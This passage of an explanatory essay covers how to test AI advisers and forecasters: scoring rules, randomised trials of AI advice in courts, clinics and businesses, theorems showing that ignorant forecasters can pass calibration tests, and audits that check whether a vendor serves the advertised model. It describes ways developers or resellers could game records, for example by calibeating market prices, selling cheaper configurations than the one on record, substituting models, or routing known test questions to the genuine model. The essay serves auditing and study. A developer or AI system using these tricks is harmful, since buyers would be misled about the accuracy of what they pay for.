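A buyer who only wants a good recommendation can avoid randomness by giving up on honest forecasts for the rejected options. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a share of the profit, which gives the expert a reason to recommend the most profitable option. Othman and Sandholm had shown that a suitable rule can also secure an honest forecast for the recommended option. One such rule gives the adviser a point for each success and subtracts the Brier score. An adviser who honestly forecasts a probability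 q then expects

q − q(1 − q) = q²

points, which is highest for the option most likely to succeed. In the example, the system expects 0.36 points if the user takes A and 0.0025 if the user takes B. But the system can give B any forecast below A's without losing points, so a claimed gain of 15 points remains unproven. The rule also gives more points for easy cases.

All of these rules assume that the adviser has no other interest in the decision. A shopping assistant whose developer earns commission on some products has such an interest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts of this kind and proposes compensating them for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests. That would be difficult for a user who doesn't know about the commission.

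### Switching some decisions at random

Randomness also makes it possible to measure the gain directly. After the system has logged its recommendation, a random draw decides whether the user follows it or takes the alternative. For each case i, let e be the probability of following the advice. F is 1 if the user follows it and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the result is a success and 0 otherwise. The estimate over n cases is

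gain = (1/n) Σ [ FᵢYᵢ / eᵢ − (1 − Fᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − eᵢ) ]

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. As in the decision markets, a result counts for more if the draw was unlikely to produce it.

Take 1,000 decisions in which each has a 90% chance of following the advice. Of the 900 that follow it, 630 (70%) succeed. Of the 100 switched at random to the alternative, 60 (60%) succeed. The formula gives 630/0.9 = 700 and 60/0.1 = 600, and dividing the difference by 1,000 gives a gain of 10 points. The standard error is

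√(0.7 × 0.3/900 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 20 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 switched cases. Switching half of the decisions would reduce the standard error to 3 points. However, if the true gain is 10 points, it would also cost about 50 successes instead of 10.

The weights matter when the organiser is more likely to switch some decisions than others. In a made-up example, the organiser switches 20% of minor cases and 2% of serious ones.

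| Cases | Success when following the advice | Success when switched |
|---|---|---|
| 500 minor | 360 of 400 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| 500 serious | 245 of 490 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All, unweighted | 605 of 890 (68%) | 84 of 110 (76%) |
| All, weighted | 70% | 60% |

The advice adds 10 points in both groups. It looks harmful in the unweighted totals because most of the switched cases were minor ones that usually turn out well, and weighting corrects this.

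The developer shouldn't control the draw, or it could move cases that looked hopeless to the other group. Some people will ignore the draw and do what they prefer. The organiser should still count them in the group the draw assigned them to, because removing them would make the groups different again.

This kind of randomisation is unacceptable for many decisions. No hospital should use a random draw to send home a patient with chest pain whom its system recommends admitting, and no court should jail people by lottery. It is also hard to justify for anything irreversible, such as selling a house, or when there is already good evidence that the alternative is worse. It suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which supplier to try or when to send a reminder, provided the people affected have consented where consent is needed. An organiser could also randomise only close calls, where the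 system forecasts 56% for one option and 54% for the other, but that would measure the gain only for those decisions, where it is probably small.

### Randomising who sees the advice

When it would be wrong to randomise a decision, it may still be acceptable to randomise whether the person deciding sees the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a promise to return or to require cash bail. In about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score. The score is a simple formula based on age and criminal history, a much older kind of system than today's AI models.

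The judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and about 75% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation didn't significantly improve the decisions. Following the formula every time would probably have made them worse, mostly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have led to worse decisions.

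Nobody can observe how a person held on bail would have behaved if released. But random assignment means that both groups contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well. If the judge releases 20 more of these people in one of two equal-sized groups, that group must have about 20 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

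A trial like this measures the advice and the person's response together, so even excellent advice will show no effect if judges ignore it. A court deciding whether to buy the system needs to know what will happen when its own judges use it, even if this way of measuring may seem unfair to a developer.

### Asking experts to judge the advice

Even without randomisation, an organiser can give several advisers the same logged cases, so that none benefits from easier ones. But when two advisers disagree, the log has a result only for the option the user took. Experts can instead judge each recommendation on the information available when the adviser gave it. They shouldn't know the outcome, because a reasonable decision that ended badly is easy to mistake for a bad one.

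*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used experts to compare an AI system with doctors at a virtual clinic run with the Cedars-Sinai hospital group. The AI questioned each patient by chat and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then saw the patient by video and made the decision. Four experienced doctors reviewed the cases where the two differed and a sample of those where they agreed. Across 461 visits, they rated the AI's recommendations as optimal 77.1% of the time and the doctors' decisions 67.1% of the time. They judged the AI's advice better in 20.8% of cases and worse in 11.3%.

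The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, which may have raised or lowered their ratings. K Health, which makes the system, paid for the study, and its employees helped to run the reviews. The choice of cases also favoured the AI, because they covered only five groups of symptoms, on which earlier work had shown it to be accurate, and left out 133 visits for which it had withheld advice because its confidence was low. The doctors could scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did, so the study wasn't a clean comparison between the AI and doctors working without it. The study is decent evidence that the AI gives sound advice on common complaints when its confidence is high, but it doesn't show whether patients got better sooner.

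### What happened to people whose advisers used AI

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial in Kenya that measured both expert ratings and patients' health. They tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes as they type and warns them about possible mistakes. According to Michigan Public (2026), it used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the results came out in June 2026. The trial ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, while another 51 worked without it. The two groups saw 9,691 patients in total.

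When clinicians had the tool, the odds that an expert reviewer would rate their treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher, and the odds for a diagnosis were 74% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for the groups' different mixes of clinics and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial couldn't rule out that the tool made no difference to treatment failure.

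The trial also couldn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, though the true number could be zero. To reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need at least 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had. The tool costs about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be well worth it.

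Reviewers examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The same advice might therefore have produced better results if clinicians had followed more of it.

A developer could describe this trial in very different ways without saying anything false. A British research centre involved in the trial used the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), which is true of the ratings. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, "something I would have missed on any other day". She may well be right, but only a comparison group can show how often the tool helps clinicians catch something they would otherwise have missed.

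Business advice has had equally mixed results. In 2023, researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a random half of them a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp, as described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no significant effect on average revenue and profit. An earlier version of the paper, by Otis and colleagues, found that owners who had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8%. Results for subgroups are less reliable than the overall result, and newer models may give better advice.

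Both kinds of owner had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. Someone reading the adviser's log could not have told the owners it helped from those it may have harmed. Even a well-measured average gain may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular buyer will get.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

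A forecast can pose the same difficulty as a recommendation if people act on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. This influence matters much more for personal advice, which people request because they intend to act on it, than for a forecast about Greenland that few people read.

In one of their examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Suppose the borrower has a 10% risk of default at the normal rate, the system forecasts 20%, and the higher rate raises the risk to 20%. The forecast was wrong when the system made it, but the record will show perfect calibration, so it can hide the harm that a self-fulfilling forecast causes.

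Self-defeating forecasts make a record look worse than it should. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and cause a jam. The same happens with useful warnings. A system might tell a shopkeeper that she has an 80% chance of running out of milk by Sunday. She orders more and doesn't run out, so the system gets a bad Brier score of 0.64.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Suppose a road would have a 30-minute delay if the app forecast none, and each minute of forecast delay keeps away enough drivers to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of 20 minutes then comes true, because it cuts the delay by 10 minutes. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to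 the forecast without sudden jumps. But a forecast that comes true isn't necessarily good for anyone, as the example of the bank's borrower shows. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that a predictor can score well either by learning about the world or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, so a track record alone can't show which of these a system did.

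In medicine, a harmful system can appear to improve after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it because their prospects are worse, even though their tumours respond best to it. With invented numbers, their six-month survival might fall from 40% to 25%, while survival among patients with slow-growing tumours stays at 70%. The gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 45, so the system separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Monitoring only this ability, called discrimination, would therefore miss the harm.

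Calibration would reveal a change in this case, because the system still predicts 40% survival for patients when only 25% of them now survive. But calibration would also worsen if the system had saved lives. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a system that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed anyone's chances. If its forecast for a group matches both the old survival rate and the new one, the two rates must be equal.

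Conditional forecasts avoid this problem. A system that forecasts "40% with radiotherapy, 25% without" can stay calibrated while doctors use it to make better decisions. But checking both numbers still requires comparable patients treated with and without radiotherapy.

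## When a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the test

Good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. Since the 1980s, statisticians and economists have studied whether a test can distinguish a real expert from someone who knows only how the test works, and they have proved that a large class of pass-or-fail tests can't.

The best-known example is the calibration test, which the statistician Philip Dawid analysed in 1982. A forecaster states the chance of rain each day and passes if, in the long run, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and likewise for every other forecast. Dawid proved that someone who knows the true probabilities and states them will pass.

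Two forecasters may both pass a calibration test even if one knows much less than the other. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

The forecaster who always says 50% was calibrated only because half the days happened to be rainy. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that, with the right random strategy, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather will become calibrated on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". It was published seven years after the first version.

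### Staying calibrated by flipping a coin

An easier test requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple way to pass it. The forecaster starts with 50%. After that, they say 100% if their forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more.

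| Day | Forecast | Weather | Sum of forecasts | Rainy days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | Rain | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 100% | Dry | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | Rain | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | Dry | 3.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0% | Dry | 3.5 | 3 |

Whatever the weather does, the sum of the forecast probabilities never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day. So after 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days. But three of these six forecasts were certain and wrong, and their Brier score is 0.54, far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every day.

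This forecaster would fail the calibration test, because it rained on only one of the three days with a 100% forecast. No fixed rule is sure to pass, because if it rained whenever the rule gave less than a 50% chance of rain and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast would be off by at least 50 points.

Flipping a coin solves this problem, because the weather can't depend on a coin that hasn't landed yet. Suppose it has rained on five of the ten days with a 40% forecast, which is one too many, and on four of the ten days with a 50% forecast, which is one too few. The total gap is two days. The forecaster flips a coin to decide whether to say 40% or 50% next.

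| Next forecast | Total gap if it rains | Total gap if it's dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 |

Hart measures calibration error as the total gap divided by the number of days, without squaring. The error starts at 2/20, or 10 points. After the coin flip it averages 2.05/21, or about 9.8 points, whatever the weather. Choosing 40% without a coin would risk an error of 12.4 points, and choosing 50% would risk 11.9.

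The forecaster can always find either a neighbouring pair like this or a forecast that is exactly on target, because it can't rain less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. By using a finer scale of forecasts, and a weighted coin when the gaps are unequal, they can eventually make the error as small as they like.

Hart proved that N³ forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N. So 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of 10 percentage points, and 8,000 for an error of 5. A real expert may need a similar number, because even forecasts based on the true probabilities look miscalibrated until each forecast has been made on enough days.

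### Why a tougher test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass other tests besides calibration. The result covers any test of an n-day record that a forecaster who knows the true process passes with probability at least 1 − ε (95% if ε is 0.05), whatever that process is. The proof treats the test as a game.

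1. An imaginary opponent, whom game theorists call Nature, picks the weather for all n days. The forecaster picks a plan, which gives a forecast for each day depending on the weather so far. The forecaster wins by passing the test, and Nature wins if the forecaster fails.
2. Suppose Nature picks the weather at random and has to reveal the probabilities it uses. The forecaster then knows the true process and can pass at least 95% of the time by stating it.
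3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who can choose at random does as well without knowing the opponent's random strategy as they would by replying to it. In symbols,

max over ζ of min over x of P(pass) = min over ν of max over f of P(pass) ≥ 1 − ε

where ζ is the forecaster's random strategy, x is a weather sequence, ν is Nature's random strategy and f is a plan.

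4. One random strategy therefore passes at least 95% of the time on every possible weather sequence. Working it out requires knowing the test but nothing about the weather.

The game isn't finite, because a forecast can be any number between 0 and 1, so Sandroni used a more general minimax theorem. The forecaster's guarantee is then slightly below 95%, but it can be as close to 95% as we like.

Having a good reply to each opponent doesn't normally mean that a single reply works against all of them. Someone guessing which way up a coin lies can always win if they're told, but can't guarantee winning more than half the time otherwise. This coin game differs from the forecasting test in step 2, because a player who knows that the coin was flipped fairly still wins only half the time. A forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 50% passes the test, because the tester designed it to pass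 anyone who states the true probabilities, and an ignorant forecaster can exploit that leniency.

Sandroni's result covers records of a fixed length. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests that can run for as long as the tester likes, provided each rejection depends only on the forecasts and outcomes up to that point. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) extended it to tests of an infinite record, except for some mathematically exotic tests that nobody could run.

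Fines don't solve the problem either. Suppose an expert earns $1,000 for their forecasts and pays a fine if they fail the test. If real experts can have a 5% risk of failing, the fine can't exceed $20,000, or some of them will refuse the contract. But an ignorant forecaster can keep their risk of failing to almost exactly 5%, so Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that this forecaster would accept the contract too.

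### Secret tests and tests of several forecasters

These proofs make several assumptions:

- The forecaster knows the test.
- The tester judges one forecaster alone.
- The verdict is pass or fail, and anyone who states the true probabilities is likely to pass.
- The true process could be anything.
- The tester sees forecasts only for the sequence of events that actually happened.

Even picking the test at random doesn't help if the forecaster knows how likely each test is to be chosen. But no single strategy can pass every such test, so a secret test might catch an ignorant forecaster. An organiser could publish a salted hash of the test beforehand to prove later that it hadn't changed the rules. The organiser would need a new test each time, and developers might reasonably object to being judged by rules they couldn't read.

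Adding a second forecaster is more practical. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a *cross-calibration* test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, which groups days by the combination of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain and another gives 30% on the same 1,000 days. It can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if this disagreement continues, at least one of them must fail.

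Feinberg and Stewart proved that a real expert passes in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside a real expert fails with certainty, except when the true process belongs to a set that is "small" in a topological sense. Topological smallness doesn't translate into a probability, so a buyer can't conclude that an ignorant forecaster would fail, say, 99% of the time.

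A stricter version of the test prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, with rare exceptions, even if nobody taking it is a real expert. But it may also fail some real experts, and it stops working if the forecasters coordinate their random choices. A developer that secretly runs several bots could easily do that, which is another reason for organisers to find out who owns each bot.

Cross-calibration also needs a lot of data. If forecasts are multiples of 10%, two forecasters can produce 121 combinations and three can produce 1,331, so many combinations will have only a few questions.

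A tester can use the data more efficiently by comparing how much probability each forecaster gave to what happened. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, multiply together each forecaster's probabilities for the actual outcomes. If the products are L₁ and L₂, the first forecaster's rank is

L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

In their example, the true chance of rain is 50%, but one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. After five rainy and five dry days, L₁ is about 135 times L₂, so the first forecaster's rank is above 0.99. Both are wrong, but the test correctly ranks the closer one higher. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also proved that if one forecaster is right and the two disagree enough, the test will almost certainly identify the right one within a fixed number of days, not counting days when their forecasts are similar.

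### Beating a market

A test can compare a forecaster with a market price instead of a rival forecaster, and an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee a better score than the price. If the price is the event's true chance, any other forecast scores worse on average, whether the forecaster chose it by study or by coin flip.

Sandroni's proof doesn't apply here because step 2 fails. Even a forecaster who knows the true process can't beat a market whose prices already reflect it. A buyer who requires forecasters to beat the market will therefore reject some real experts, those whose knowledge is already reflected in the prices. The buyer loses little, since they can see the market price for free.

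It still matters how far a forecaster beats a benchmark, because someone who knows nothing can almost always beat it by a little. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that a forecaster passes if their forecasts gave the full set of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and the benchmark gives 50% for each. It then gives the same probability to each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. An ignorant forecaster can pick one set at random, give it zero probability, and raise the probability of every other set by about 0.1%, from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,023. They fail only if the set they picked turns out to be correct, so they pass 1,023 times out of 1,024.

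A forecaster who knows nothing can beat the market by a tiny amount almost every time, at the risk of occasional ruin, much like someone selling insurance against a very rare disaster. The imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets at the market's odds would reveal how small this edge is, because following these forecasts would turn the $1 into only about $1.001, nowhere near $20. A buyer should therefore ask how large a system's edge is and how uncertain that estimate is, not just whether the system beat the market.

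### Forecasts for events that didn't happen

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, require much more from the forecaster, who must hand over a complete theory before the first day, with a forecast for each day after every possible run of earlier weather. Even for ten days, that means 1,023 forecasts, only ten of which will apply to the weather that occurs.

In outline, the tester fixes a list of weather sequences in advance. For each sequence, the tester chooses a number of days long enough that, according to the theory, the weather has almost no chance of matching the sequence for that long and departing from it later. The theory fails if the weather does this for any sequence on the list. The chances add up to less than, say, 1%, so a real expert has less than a 1% chance of failing. To calculate these chances, the tester needs forecasts for weather that may never occur,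 which someone who forecasts one day at a time never has to provide.

Whatever random method an ignorant forecaster uses to choose a theory, it will fail the test on some weather sequences. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, and they don't recommend the test.

It might be easier to get a complete theory from an AI system than from a person, because a tester could ask a frozen copy what it would forecast after any imagined set of outcomes. This is speculative, and the number of forecasts grows quickly with the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions in sequence would require more than a million forecasts, even if the system ignored all other news.

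### Limiting what the true process can be

Testing also becomes easier if everyone agrees on roughly how the world works. Suppose each day's weather is like an independent toss of the same biased coin, and an expert claims to know the bias. The expert has to name one number at the start, such as 37%, and keep to it. An ignorant forecaster could only guess, and after several thousand days the guess would probably be visibly wrong.

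A slightly looser restriction removes this advantage. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, studied *exchangeable* processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. These behave like tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn at random. Under this restriction, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can start at 50%, gradually move towards the observed share of rainy days, and still be following a permitted theory.

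For exchangeable processes, an ignorant forecaster can again pass any test of a finite record that real experts are likely to pass. This is odd, because a long finite record is enough to estimate the coin's bias as precisely as anyone could want. Sandroni and Shmaya constructed a test that works for an infinite record.

Pomatto worked out which restrictions on the process behind the outcomes make a finite test possible. Averaging over the permitted processes must produce forecasts very different from those of any single one. Coins with a fixed bias meet this condition, because someone who averages over every possible bias keeps changing their forecast, while an expert who knows the bias never does. So do Markov processes, such as weather in which each day's chances depend only on the day before. The tester then passes a forecaster only if their forecasts gave the record a higher probability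 than the averaged forecasts did. For wars and elections, it's hard to think of a restriction that everybody would accept.

### Users who have some idea what to expect

The theorems concern the worst case, which a user may have good reason to think unlikely. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) gives the example of a single forecast of rain. A forecaster who says at least 50% passes if it rains, and one who says less passes if it stays dry. Someone who picks a number at random passes half the time, whatever the true chance of rain. In the worst case, when the true chance is 50%, a real expert also passes half the time, so the test is useless.

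But a user who considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely would expect a real expert to pass 75% of the time. If the user started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the forecaster was a fake, a failed test should raise that to two in three. (Silva gives three in four, which appears to be a mistake.) This kind of evidence accumulates over many questions.

Even then, the user may not find out where the knowledge comes from. Silva describes a fake expert whose clients reveal useful private information when they ask for advice. The expert pools this information to give good advice, which attracts more clients, as the priests at Delphi may have done. Silva admits there can be no empirical example, since a successful fake would look like a real expert. An AI service with millions of users could in principle work the same way. Users may care only that the advice is useful, which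 it would be as long as they kept coming.

### What this means for AI records

There seems to be no documented case of anyone selling AI forecasts made with these random strategies. Explicit methods exist for passing calibration tests, but as Sandroni and Shmaya point out, the general theorems don't show how to construct a strategy in practice. Even for ten yes-or-no questions with forecasts in multiples of 10%, there are 11 to the power of 1,023 possible plans.

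The theorems also assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In ForecastBench, a developer submits hundreds of forecasts at once and waits weeks or longer for the outcomes, so it could correct its calibration only one batch at a time. A dishonest developer probably wouldn't bother with such corrections, because always forecasting the long-run average is a much easier way to look calibrated.

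Certifying AI systems by calibration alone would still be a mistake. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, proved that people who act on calibrated forecasts couldn't have done better in the long run by consistently choosing a different action whenever they saw a particular forecast. This guarantee is useful but weak. In the town where rainy and dry days alternate, someone who hears "50%" every morning may sensibly carry an umbrella every day, though a better forecaster could have told them to leave it at home half the time.

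Calibration is also easy to add to someone else's forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a method they call *calibeating*. When another forecaster says 80%, the copier looks up how often events happened after that forecaster's earlier 80% forecasts, and gives that frequency as their own forecast. In the long run, the copier's Brier score is at least as good as the original forecaster's would be with perfect calibration. The copier needs no knowledge of the events and only has to see the other forecasts before the deadline. Contest organisers should therefore hide rivals' forecasts until everyone has answered, as Metaculus did with its Pros.

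Organisers can't hide market prices, so a developer could try the same method on them. If events priced at 5% happened only 3% of the time, a system that always answered 3% to those questions would have an average edge of 0.0004. Its forecasts would be slightly better than the freely available prices, even though it used no other information about any particular event.

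## Tying the record to the system that the user consults

A record that shows real skill is no use to a buyer who consults a different system. Two systems with the same name can differ, because a developer can change any of an AI forecaster's many parts without telling anyone.

The system that the user consults is built around a model, whose *weights* are the billions of numbers it learned in training. The developer writes instructions for the model, connects it to tools such as web search, and limits how long it may reason. The developer may also run the model several times and average the answers, and an employee may correct the result. All of these can affect accuracy. For example, Metaculus' bots did better with more time to reason, and ForecastBench's did better when they could see market prices. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds less obvious parts, including safety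 filters and *routing*, the rules that decide which model handles a request.

A committed entry should therefore identify the whole configuration.

| Part | What the entry should record |
|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the weights, or the exact dated version if another company runs the model |
| Instructions | A hash of the full text |
| Tools and search | The tools available and a saved copy of everything they returned |
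| Runs | Each run's answer, its random seed and the rule for combining the answers |
| Computing budget | The limits on reasoning and searching |
| Human editing | The original answer as well as the edited one |
| Product | Which product, if any, gives customers this configuration |

The developer can keep the details secret by committing to them with a salted hash and showing them only to an auditor.

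### How the product can differ from the system on record

A developer can earn its record with an expensive configuration and sell a cheaper one. Suppose a system's forecasts on the same question vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance raises the expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01 for a single run and by 0.001 for an average of ten. A developer that logs ten-run averages but sells single runs saves 90% of the computing cost, and its customers get a Brier score 0.009 worse than the one on record, which would eliminate many systems' entire advantage.

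An auditor can check for this without waiting for outcomes. The auditor asks the product new questions through an ordinary customer account, then has the developer run them through the configuration on record. If both give averages of ten runs, their forecasts will typically differ by about 4.5 points. If the product gives single runs, the typical gap is about 10.5 points, which is large enough to detect with a few dozen questions. The auditor should question the product before the developer knows which questions are part of the test.

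A model can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall report that the name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024 and that DeepSeek has used it for several versions of its model. Such a name, called an *alias*, points to whichever version the company currently recommends. All nine AI companies in their sample also offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each alias currently pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model customers were using was the one in its safety evaluation.

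In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 commercial interfaces to AI models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each interface the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 interfaces. The method costs about 14 cents a year per interface, but at the time only 23% of the interfaces on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned the probabilities it needs. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

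Some changes to a system are accidental. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its models from choosing the most likely next word. As a result, some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A forecaster built on those models would have become worse even if its developer had changed nothing.

People may also improve a system's forecasts before logging them. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance to a merger that the companies called off that morning, and an employee changes the forecast to 2%. The Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.0004. If one forecast in 20 contains a mistake like this, correcting these mistakes adds about 0.0045 to the average edge. Scoring only the corrected forecasts is fine if an employee also checks every customer's forecast, but most customers probably get theirs within minutes,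 unchecked. The developer should log both versions and publish a score for each.

Choosing among runs is a less visible kind of editing. An employee could run the system five times and log the answer that looks most sensible. To prevent this, the rules can fix the number of runs and require each random seed to be derived from the question's number.

### Testing whether a seller supplies the advertised model

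Many developers of forecasting systems rent their model from another company, so a cheaper model may replace it without their knowledge. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 of these services, which had been used in 187 academic papers.

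The team tested 24 models across three of the services by *fingerprinting*, sending carefully chosen prompts and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model only loosely. In a trial where the team knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged honest sellers 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions.

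Those error rates are too low to explain 11 failures, but the method may still have misidentified some of the substitutes. Two services' "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Such a small model should score far lower. These resellers operate without the AI companies' permission, so their failure rate is weak evidence about official services.

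A reseller can provide the right model and still give worse answers than the model's developer does. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money.

A more careful cheat would replace only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor collects 200 answers, runs its own copy of the advertised model, and calculates how improbable each answer is under that model. Honest sellers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, so the test adjusts for the overall level and counts the answers that still stand out. It wrongly flagged each of 26 presumably honest interfaces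 less than 7% of the time.

The table shows how often the test caught a simulated seller of Qwen3.8-27B that used default settings and secretly replaced some answers.

| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
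| Qwen3.6-27B from its own developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test is good at detecting a switch to a different kind of model, but it can completely miss a switch to last year's version of the same model. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so only the developer could run the test on a closed model such as Claude.

*Quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, is also hard to detect from text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. The quantized models scored about as well as the originals on most benchmarks, so a buyer might lose little. Cai and colleagues warn that a seller could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Forecasting tournaments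 publish their questions, so a developer could easily do the same with them.

If a forecaster uses tools, its choice of tools offers another clue to which model version it runs on. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that models choose in set situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its developers' tests.

### Proving which system answered

The easiest evidence to produce is a signed statement from the company that runs the model, giving the exact version, the settings, and hashes of the question and answer. Signing takes a fraction of a second. Buyers still have to trust the company, but it would have difficulty explaining away a false statement it has signed if an employee or a later audit exposed it.

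An auditor could also rerun the system to see if it gives the same answer, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely next word. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. That order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the time.

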